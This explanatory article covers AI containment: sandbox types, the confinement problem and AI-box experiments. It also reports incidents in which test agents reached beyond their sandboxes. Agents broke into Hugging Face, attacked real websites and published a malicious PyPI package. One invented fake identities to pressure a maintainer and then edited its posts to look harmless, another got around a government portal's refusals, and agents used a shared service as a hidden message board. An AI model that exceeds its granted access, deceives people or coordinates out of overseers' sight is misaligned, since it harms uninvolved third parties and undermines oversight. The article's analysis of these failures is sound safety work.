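# Containing AI systems: what sandboxes limit, what models can reach, and where they can still be stopped

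## What containment means for an AI system

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can affect by controlling the environment in which it runs. Engineers restrict the files the system can open, the machines it can contact and the accounts it can use, and these restrictions hold whatever the system's aims are. The methods come from computer security, which has dealt with untrusted programs for more than fifty years. Older writing on AI uses "boxing" and "confinement" for the same thing.

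Most current interest in containment concerns agents. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it plans, uses tools, receives the results and continues. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. A surrounding program, the runtime, passes the user's request to the model together with descriptions of the available tools. The model produces text. If the text contains a tool call, such as a command to execute or a file to write, the runtime carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its limit on steps. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to termination. Because the model only produces text and affects the world only when other software acts on that text, containment works on that other software.

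Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that one failure could do. The second part, called the blast radius, is the most damage a system could do with the access it has. A developer can try to cap it by having a person approve each action. Anthropic did this at first with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests may have deserved approval. The company then put technical limits around the agent and let it work freely within them, and permission requests fell by 84%.

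### One agent, one missing library

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add charts to a sales program. The program needs a charting library that isn't installed on the machine. The agent has to download the library from a public registry (an online collection of free software packages), install it, and run the program to check that the charts appear, as programmers routinely do.

Without containment, the agent's commands on an ordinary laptop can do nearly everything the developer can, including deleting the family photographs. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. For this job, the sandbox might let the agent read and change only the folder that holds the sales program. The sandbox's boundary is the set of technical limits that separate it from everything else.

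The download complicates this because it requires egress, which is traffic that leaves a sandbox for other systems. Even a simple download begins with an outgoing request, which can carry data out. Blocking all egress would make the task impossible, so the usual compromise is an allowlist, which permits listed destinations or actions and blocks all others. Here the list could contain only the registry's address.

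Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give their holder access to a system. The developer's laptop probably holds several, perhaps one for the company's cloud account and one for its customer database. Fetching a free charting library requires none of them. The principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, is to give a program only the access its task needs, so a careful developer keeps these credentials out of the sandbox. Anthropic does this because nobody can extract a key from a sandbox that never held it, whether the trouble starts with a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself.

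Even in this small example, the sandbox has to contain the package as well as the agent, because installing a package often means running code that strangers wrote. The one entry on the allowlist may also permit more than it seems to. For example, a registry that serves downloads may also accept uploads. Anthropic came to regard an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can reach every function that a permitted site offers. If the developer later asks the agent to publish the finished program, the agent will need a credential, and someone will have to change what the sandbox allows.

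### Forms of isolation

Something other than the contained system should enforce the boundary around it. Pirch and colleagues make this point by treating the language model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose requests must be checked by something with more authority. They examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four enforced file access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so a flaw in that code could undo the limits.

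A well-built sandbox enforces its limits at a lower level of the system than the program it contains. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program must go through it to reach files, memory or the network. A hypervisor is software that uses processor features to run one complete operating system inside another. The four main forms of isolation differ mostly in whether the kernel or a hypervisor enforces the limits.

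| Form | What enforces the boundary | What it costs a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel of the machine the agent works on, which checks each request against a set of rules | Little delay; work stops where the rules block a file or site that the task needs |
| Container | The host machine's kernel, which gives the program its own view of files, processes and network | A short start-up; no access to the user's files unless someone connects them |
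| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, with help from the processor | The start-up of a whole second operating system; harder access to graphics processors |
| Air gap | The physical absence of a network connection | No downloads; a person has to carry every package in |

Claude Code uses a process sandbox. The agent can read files on the user's machine and write inside the project folder, and the network is off by default. This suits programmers, who want the agent to work on their real files and can judge an unusual command before approving it. The weak spot is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the rules to each command, and a tired user can approve an exception without checking it.

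In Anthropic's chat service, Claude writes and runs code in a container on the company's servers. The container's files disappear when the session ends. Because the agent has no lasting workspace and can't see the user's own files, it poses little risk to the user but is also limited in what it can do for them. A plain container shares its kernel with everything else on the host, so Anthropic adds gVisor, a layer that handles the program's requests before they reach the real kernel.

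For Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office workers who may never have typed a command, Anthropic chose a virtual machine. The user picks a folder, and the hypervisor prevents the agent from seeing the rest of the computer. The first version ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was useless whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside, which it judged would have little effect on security. Corporate security teams rely on software that monitors the programs on each computer, and Anthropic had not foreseen that this software would be unable to see inside the virtual machine.

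An air gap is the strictest option for stopping network traffic, but *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists several shortcomings. Developers under pressure create connections to get around the inconvenience. Electronic equipment gives off radio signals, which a program could in principle modulate to send data out. Most importantly, an air gap does nothing to protect the test results, monitoring and hardware inside it. Commercial agents have a further problem, because the model usually runs in the developer's data centre while its tools run somewhere else. An air gap around the tools would cut the agent off from its own model.

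In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. They expected more and recommended using layers of different kinds, so that one flaw would not open the whole system. Anthropic reports that its hypervisors, containers and kernel filters proved dependable, while the failures came in the newer components its own engineers had written around them. These findings are compatible, because a mature product can contain undiscovered flaws while the newer code around it is easier to get through. But Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and a layer that held against the models and attackers of one period may not hold against later ones.

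### Alignment, stolen weights and regulatory sandboxes

Alignment means trying to give a system the right aims, or at least acceptable ones, while containment is designed for a system whose aims are unknown. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues treated containment as a temporary aid to alignment. A system would need no container if it had both value learning, which means it learns what people value and furthers it, and corrigibility, which means it helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. But developers were very unlikely to get either property right at the first attempt, so they would need somewhere safe to test their systems.

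Containment is now used outside the laboratory, as a permanent part of the products companies ship. One reason is that training and filters make harmful actions less likely but don't rule them out. The model that Anthropic uses to review Claude's commands misses about 17% of the actions that go further than the user wanted. Another reason is that a model can cause damage by doing what its user asks. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee was tricked into pasting instructions into Claude, which then sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic commented that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Blocking outbound network traffic would have prevented the leak, even though better alignment with the user's wishes would not have.

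Containment limits what an AI system can affect, while protecting model weights prevents their theft. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without a sandbox. The same control on outgoing traffic serves both purposes when the worry is that a system might copy its own weights to another machine. Apart from this overlap, a company can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, an agent whose weights are well protected can still wipe a customer's database.

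European law adds a confusing third meaning of "sandbox". A "regulatory sandbox" under the EU's AI Act is a supervised trial in which a public authority lets a company develop and test a product for a limited time under an agreed plan. The term doesn't imply any technical barrier around the software, and some of these trials take place in real-world conditions.

### From confinement to the AI box

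The technical problem of containment predates any AI system that would need it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, such as a tax calculator run on their accounts. The customer can see evidence of bad calculations in the wrong answers, but there will usually be no sign if the program secretly passes the accounts to its owner. Lampson wanted to let the customer run any program with an assurance that it could not leak the data.

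Total isolation would confine a program by barring it from calling any other program. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", because a program needs the operating system for almost everything, and even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, under which anything a confined program calls must either be confined as well or be trusted by the customer. Some part of the system has to be trusted, and Lampson chose the supervisor, roughly what engineers now call the kernel.

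He then sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places that the confined program can write to and someone else can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which can carry a few extra bits of information in the amount charged. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is, which another program can observe. For the last two kinds, Lampson proposed that the customer decide what goes into them and the supervisor enforce that decision, by slowing the program down if necessary. Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so he also offered a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage, limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. He doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system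 of even moderate complexity.

Lampson doubted that every channel could be found, and he described a choice between tolerating some leakage and accepting the overhead of preventing it. Both points still hold. But the untrusted program he considered had its malicious behavior written in advance, whereas an agent composes its actions during the run, in response to what it finds. Lampson was also concerned only with information getting out, and an agent with write access to a database can do harm without leaking anything.

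Writers on advanced AI have considered whether a machine much cleverer than its keepers might persuade them to release it. By July 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had tested this twice in role-plays, with himself as the AI and a volunteer as the gatekeeper. He offered the gatekeeper $10 the first time and $20 the second for keeping the AI in the box, and each conversation had to last at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let him out. Babcock and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that other people later repeated the result.

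The AI-box experiments are thin evidence. They involved two volunteers with very little at stake, and outsiders cannot examine what persuaded them because Yudkowsky (2002), in the mailing-list message *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, declined to publish the conversations. He did not want people to read them and conclude that they would have kept the box closed. The experiments show only that some people will sometimes open the box for a human persuader within an evening. Anthropic's figures on permission requests suggest that a gatekeeper might also open it because they have stopped reading the requests.

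One approach to containment is to build an "oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed this approach and found considerable difficulties even with such a restricted system. The main problem is that people act on the answers, and a capable enough oracle might use them to mislead, bribe or frighten its operators into giving it more access. Restricting the oracle to a few yes-or-no answers limits what it can communicate, but also removes most of its usefulness.

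The 2016 and 2017 papers by Babcock and colleagues brought the two traditions together, beginning with laboratory testing. The researchers imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability at most mental tasks, that learns to play Super Mario for the highest score. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A sufficiently able system might use such a bug to raise its score, then look for another in the software that runs the game, and so reach an ordinary server without any hostile intention. The researchers concluded that tests to show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

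Their requirements for a container therefore go beyond blocking internet access. The container has to keep accurate logs, so that researchers can see what the system actually computed. It also has to include tripwires, automatic checks that shut the system down when something looks wrong and that the system cannot remove. Researchers should be able to repeat a test exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and run several tests side by side without information passing between them. No software available in 2016 met all of these requirements, though the three researchers thought that engineers could build a suitable container largely from existing parts. Yampolskiy was more pessimistic in a later survey, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he concluded that powerful systems cannot be contained and cited an attempt to prove this for arbitrary programs.

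### Who draws the boundary

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment, which includes virtual machines, firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably reduces speed or convenience. Heavy containment, such as allowing a system only a handful of yes-or-no answers, severely limits what anyone can do with it. They predict that developers in a race will rule out heavy measures, because whoever adopted them would fall behind, and that responsible developers will accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. On this account, the strength of a sandbox depends as much on competition as on the danger of the system inside it, which makes containment a matter of governance as well as engineering.

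The developer decides how tightly to contain a model and can revise that decision. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. Its reason is that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, more is lost by not deploying them. In April 2026, the company also judged that the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too large for release. Both decisions may have been sound, but the same company weighed the benefit and the risk each time.

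Developers have reasons to contain their systems well, since their own servers are often the first thing an agent can reach and customers leave after an accident. But these reasons cover only damage that hurts the developer. Some damage falls on people who never agreed to the risk, as in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and whoever causes it tends to spend too little on preventing it.

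Outsiders could correct for that if they could see the boundary, but mostly they cannot. Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that others could audit it, but the code does not show how a particular company has configured the sandbox or which credentials are inside it. Corporate customers of Claude Cowork had the virtual machine on their own computers but still could not watch what happened in it; Anthropic offered them logs to collect afterwards. The people who would be affected by an escape from a test can see even less. Developers train and test unreleased models in sandboxes on their own premises or in rented data centres, and outsiders can see these only if the developer allows it or the law requires it.

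## Three ways a boundary fails

In the summer of 2026, agents inside several developers' test sandboxes got into systems that belonged to other people, and outsiders learned a good deal about the sandboxes as a result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have each acknowledged at least one such case or an attempt at one. The cases had different causes, so a measure that would have prevented one would often not have prevented another.

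Suppose the coding agent that needs a charting library has damaged another company's server. It may have broken through the boundary by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforces it. The boundary may never have been closed, because somebody forgot to switch on the rule that blocks outgoing traffic. Or the boundary may have held while the agent misused access that the developer had allowed, for example by uploading something harmful to the registry it needed only for downloads. In that last case, every technical limit worked as intended, but containment failed because the limits allowed too much.

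### Broken through: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it had switched off some safeguards for the test, called ExploitGym, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, which let them install tools without contacting a public registry.

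Starting on July 8, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and reached the public internet. Several of them inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Between July 10 and July 13, they obtained credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them together with flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems.

By the end the agents had run their own code on 41 production workers, the parts of Hugging Face's live service that process uploaded datasets. They fully controlled at least one of the underlying machines and had administrator access to a connected cluster, a group of machines managed as one. They went from a single worker to that kind of access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, parts of which they put in public repositories on the same site.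 On July 13 one agent changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody merged it. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model in a test configuration with reduced safeguards, also took part.

Hugging Face published its own first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. Its investigators had more than 17,000 logged events to work through. The company had rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement, but it was still checking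 whether customer data was affected.

The two accounts agree, which is some evidence that they are accurate, because Hugging Face, the victim, wrote first and without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face's later, longer postmortem is less independent because OpenAI contributed to it (Fortune, 2026).

Other parties suffered smaller intrusions. From July 9 to July 13 the agents used someone's account on another online service, which OpenAI doesn't name, to store stolen credentials and attack files. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised. On July 19 agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and may have exposed a limited portion of it to internet traffic. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

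Agents had already reached the internet on May 26 through a flaw in the package service. From June 26 to July 4, agents in ExploitGym runs held administrator control of the service, until their activity overloaded it. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, blocked the routes it knew of and resumed testing on July 7, but agents reached the internet again a day later.

### Never closed: the tests that Irregular built

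OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The reviewers found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model got into the systems of a real organisation. All of them happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag.

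The prompts falsely described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access. Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests, had supplied the environments, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left them with a live connection. The agents therefore did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet. Once online, they used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords.

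In four of the runs, the model was Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional company a name that a real company's website also used. After failing to get what it needed from the simulated target, the model found the real site and attacked it. Anthropic's first report mentions stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's later, fuller assessment describes worse damage. In the run its researchers examined most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of all the site's users, pulled their chat histories and deleted a user account. The researchers also noticed accounts in the database with names like those of test users, and suspect that other AI agents had been there before.

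Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed and run it by then. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of those systems leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database.

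The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through the test. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, broke into an outside organisation's systems, downloaded files and installed a script that gave it remote control. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic's first review missed a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model got administrator access to a third party's machine, changed the machine's settings to make it easier to enter, and read one person's personal information.

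Six runs out of 141,006 can't be used as a failure rate, because the total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and many of those may have had no live connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached before its July report had not noticed the intrusions, so nobody would have known about them if Anthropic hadn't checked its own records.

Google's case became public later and with much less detail. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, relays reports by Reuters and *The Guardian* that Google's model Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations in May 2026, during an evaluation by Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be closed but had an unintended route to the internet. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. Google said that the model stopped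 all three times and that the organisations had been notified. It reportedly did not disclose the incidents publicly at first because it judged that the companies had suffered no damage. Raftari treats the account as provisional because Google has published no technical report.

OpenAI had a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Irregular found that OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake during one of its tests and broke into a real website. That website, too, shared its name with the fictional company in the exercise.

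All four of Anthropic's incidents, the three Gemini intrusions and this OpenAI case happened in tests from a single supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, which seems partly right. A developer that buys a test from outside also gets the supplier's network settings, and one supplier's practices can be repeated across several laboratories. But the clients could have checked those settings before they put an unreleased model inside.

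### Permitted access misused: AISI's tests and the Medicare portal

In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave AI agents access to the open internet while comparing two simulated networks. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks disabled. It wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do with such a model, and the agents needed to download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and 28.

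In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

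The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, where it could not do any damage. AISI found no real-world harm, although it says that a few actions had limited effects and that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included at least one unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. This large gap is weaker evidence about the two models than it looks, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The runs were also not independent, since later agents picked up what earlier ones had left.

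In the Australian case, on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent had a more ordinary task, researching public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that this was part of an internal evaluation of the model's capabilities. The agent visited a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. It then opened public and non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, wrote files to an internal server.

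The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and said that visits to three other Australian government sites now looked entirely normal. Both statements were made while a forensic investigation was still under way. The Australian government learned of the event only on September 10, 84 days afterwards, by which time some of the evidence might have been hard to recover.

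### One run, several boundaries

The Mythos 5 run is somewhat hard to classify. Anthropic's July report says that its models reached the internet by "an open path". The later assessment adds that Mythos 5 got there at about the thirtieth of its 1,881 actions, with credentials it had found inside the exercise. This was probably not a break-in, because looking for credentials and using them is a normal part of such exercises. The live connection behind the credentials should not have existed, and it meant that the sandbox had never been closed.

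But the run continued long after that. PyPI lets anyone register and publish software, and the model used it to distribute malicious code. This was a misuse of permitted access, although the permission came from PyPI, not Anthropic. The model then used a leaked credential to open a security company's database, which had a boundary meant to keep it out. One run therefore included an open sandbox, the misuse of a public service and an intrusion into a closed system.

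So the three labels work better for single steps than for whole incidents, and each step's label has to specify whose boundary is meant. On the Australian portal, the agent stayed within the web access that OpenAI had evidently given it, but it got past the Australian government's controls, which indicated that it should stop.

| Incident | Boundary around the agent | Boundary around the outside party |
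|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents broke through it | Agents broke through it |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the shared name | Never closed | In force, but too weak to stop basic techniques |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Never closed | PyPI accepts uploads from anyone; a leaked credential opened one company's database |
| Gemini | Never closed | In force; the model guessed one password and found other credentials in public |
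| AISI's tests | Open to the internet on purpose | Held in the most serious case, because a maintainer refused the code |
| Medicare portal | Open to the internet, as the research task required | In force; the agent got around it by a method that is not public |

The developers' statements mostly concern the middle column, and the people affected care about the one on the right.

OpenAI's agents also went from misusing access they had been given to breaching a boundary. On May 12, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service was working as a message board. They exploited no flaw to write there, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service so that they could install software. When agents used a flaw to reach the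 internet on May 26, they relied partly on information from the board, and in July other agents used a rebuilt version of it to share stolen credentials. A developer that treats misused access as less serious than a breach may overlook the preparations for a breach.

Anthropic writes that neither company in the Irregular cases knew about the misconfiguration. But a source familiar with the matter told Axios that the sandboxes had internet access so that evaluators could get a realistic picture of the models, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. If that is right, Irregular may have regarded the connection as permitted while its clients thought it did not exist. The source is anonymous and the remark covers several cases, so it can't overturn Anthropic's account. It does suggest that a boundary can be "never closed" because two organisations disagreed, as well as because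 one engineer made a mistake.

### Blame and remedy

How far an unknown flaw excuses a developer depends on what the developer had reason to expect, although it seems the most excusable of the three failures because nobody can repair a flaw before it is found. Babcock and colleagues had warned developers in 2017 to expect such flaws. OpenAI had better evidence, because its agents had already got through the same package service in May and again in June. The flaw they used in July was new to everyone, but it was reasonably likely that the service had another flaw.

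The same record shows the limits of repairing flaws one at a time. OpenAI blocked the known routes on July 5 and 6, but by July 9 agents had found others. After July 20, it removed the package service from the research environment, blocked all outgoing traffic by default, and required stronger isolation for every workload. OpenAI now assumes that any single part may be compromised, so it relies on several independent controls. This costs money and slows research. OpenAI says its earlier arrangement was a compromise between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

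Failures in which the boundary was never closed are much easier to prevent, by testing the connection before the run starts. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it lists checks that either company could have made, including validating every internet path and monitoring the logs live. Assigning blame is harder. The supplier built the environment, the developer put a model with disabled safeguards inside it, and each apparently assumed that the other had taken care of the isolation. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as though the responsibility were its alone, and it has since set requirements that outside partners must meet. That seems right, because the developer is the only party that knows what its unreleased model might do, and it can refuse to start the test.

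A model can still behave badly after a misconfigured sandbox gives it an open connection, and fixing the sandbox won't correct that behavior the next time a boundary fails. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, saying that its models had believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and concluded that they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, though the facts about the network had not changed.

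When an agent misuses access it was permitted, the boundary has no gap to repair, and attention turns to whoever granted the access. AISI accepts part of the blame, writing that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. It also says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement. The programmer Simon Willison is more critical. He finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set to work on a hacking exercise, with open internet access and filters disabled, attacked real targets. He has a point about the attacks in general, but it is less clear that anyone should have foreseen an agent inventing several people to wear down a stranger. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of that kind or severity.

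To narrow agents' access, AISI is building finer network controls into its simulated networks, like those it already used in all its other evaluations, and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. This should work reasonably well for a hacking exercise, where the agent needs a known set of tools and has no reason to write to strangers.

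An allowlist would have helped less in the Medicare case. An agent that researches health spending has to visit sites that nobody listed in advance, and an allowlist of useful Australian sources would have included the Medicare statistics portal anyway. The agent went wrong in what it did after a legitimate site refused its request. To stop that, a control would have to judge individual actions, which is much harder than judging addresses.

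The victims had to make some of the repairs. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, and an Australian minister asked for the portal's data to be moved from an ageing system to a better-protected one. These are sensible precautions against any intruder, but they don't shift the blame to the victims, because none of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test.

### Whether "escape" is the right word

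In computer security, a "sandbox escape" happens when a program gets past the limits that a sandbox enforces. By that definition, OpenAI's agents escaped. Raftari still objects to the term for the Hugging Face case, arguing that talk of escaping containment treats several distinct boundary failures as one. The objection is fair because the incident was complex, but any summary has to leave something out, and getting past the sandbox made the rest of the incident possible.

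The everyday meaning of the word is more misleading, because it suggests that the models left and that getting out was their goal. In fact, they kept running on OpenAI's computers while their commands reached other people's, and they were looking for the answers to a test.

The word "escape" is wrong for the other cases. AISI states that no model escaped its sandbox, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported it the same way. Anthropic says that Claude never deliberately tried to escape, and the connection was already live, so there was little to escape from. The confusion persists even in coverage that distinguishes the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* criticizes headlines in which AI is "breaking free" and classes the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as different kinds of failure, but its opening sentence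 describes both companies' agents as "escaping" their test environments.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what AISI observed "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. The phrase could cover all three kinds of case, since in each, an agent pursued its assigned task by means that nobody had approved. But it describes only the agent's conduct, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the sandbox was broken, open or working as designed.

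One argument for using "escape" broadly is that a developer that reserves the word for broken sandboxes can truthfully announce that nothing escaped, even when its model has deleted a stranger's user account. A better way to address this is to report the state of the sandbox separately from whose systems the agent entered without permission. "Unauthorised access" describes what happened to Hugging Face, to the company with the unlucky name and to the Medicare portal, regardless of how the agent got out.

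## What a contained system can reach

OpenAI gave its test agents access to a package service, and from there they got into Hugging Face. Engineers who want to contain an agent therefore have to consider both its granted reach and its effective reach. Granted reach is the resources the agent has permission to use. Effective reach is the resources it could actually get to, given its skill, including through other systems. Engineers can read granted reach from the sandbox's settings, but they have to work out effective reach and may get it wrong.

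Research on access control makes similar distinctions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to an agent under stated conditions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses "effective authority" for every operation on a resource that an agent can cause at a given moment, directly or through a credential or another program. This is close to effective reach, but the paper's guarantees don't cover credentials or channels that the owner forgot to declare. Effective reach includes these, and the agents that entered Hugging Face relied on them.

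### A map of resources

Effective reach is easier to work out on a map where each resource is a point and an arrow from A to B means that control of A can yield control of B. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) maps permissions this way, with an arrow from a user to her own calendar and none to anyone else's. To cover steps that nobody has permitted, each arrow also needs a number showing how difficult the step is.

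The effective reach of a system with skill *s* is everything it can get to from its granted resources by following arrows of difficulty *s* or less. This includes the granted resources, whatever those arrows lead to, whatever can be reached from there, and so on until nothing new turns up. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) defines reach in nearly the same way, as the smallest set that contains the starting resources and everything obtainable from resources in the set, but it counts only conversions that designers have registered in advance.

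Take an invented agent with two granted resources, a workspace and a package service. The map has four arrows:

| From | To | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | Shared store | 1 |
| Package service | Internet | 6 |
| Internet | Exposed credential | 2 |
| Exposed credential | Outside company | 4 |

At skill 5 the agent reaches the workspace, the package service and the shared store. It is skilled enough to follow the arrows beyond the internet, but it can't reach the points where they start. At skill 6 it reaches all six resources, which puts another company at risk.

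An agent can reach a resource if it has enough skill for the hardest step on the easiest route there. The only route to the outside company has steps of difficulty 6, 2 and 4, so an agent needs skill 6 to reach it. Making the credential harder to find, for example by raising that step from 2 to 5, would not stop an agent of skill 6. Removing the arrow from the package service to the internet would limit that agent, and any more skilled one, to three resources, provided the map shows every arrow.

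That condition is hard to meet, because nobody can draw an arrow for a flaw that nobody has found. Even when the arrows are known, it can be hard to work out what a system can reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that it is generally difficult to decide whether a user could ever acquire a given right, unless designers restrict how permissions can change.

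The map also reduces an agent's skill to a single number, which treats finding software flaws and persuading strangers as the same ability, though a model may be much better at one of them. Success also depends partly on chance. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting past a step on each independent attempt, 300 attempts give it about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Some steps need two resources together, as at Hugging Face, where the agents combined exposed credentials with software flaws. Simple arrows can't show this, but *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* defines a conversion so that it can have several inputs. The map also leaves out time and defenders, so a month-long intrusion that sets off alarms looks the same as a one-minute intrusion that sets off none.

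### From reach to blast radius

A system's blast radius depends on both which resources it can reach and what it can do with them. An agent that can read a company's main database might leak it, while an agent that can also write to it might destroy it as well. Anthropic says that companies can deploy the read-only agent far more widely. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a folder can be read-only, open to changes, or open to changes but not deletions, and the worst case differs with each setting.

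An estimate of the blast radius based only on the access a system was granted will be too low whenever that access leads to something else. Anthropic describes Cowork's blast radius as the folder the user has shared, but adds that this holds only until the user adds connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as email. Each connector adds a service through which the agent can reach others.

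Parisel's "compositional blast radius" measures how far apart two actions lie in a company's structure, with extra weight for sensitive areas. It can therefore identify an agent whose permissions join two distant departments. However, the distance between two actions on the same resource is zero, even if one reads a file and the other deletes it. A company could use the measure to decide which agents to review first, but it would still have to estimate the potential damage separately.

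### Kinds of resource

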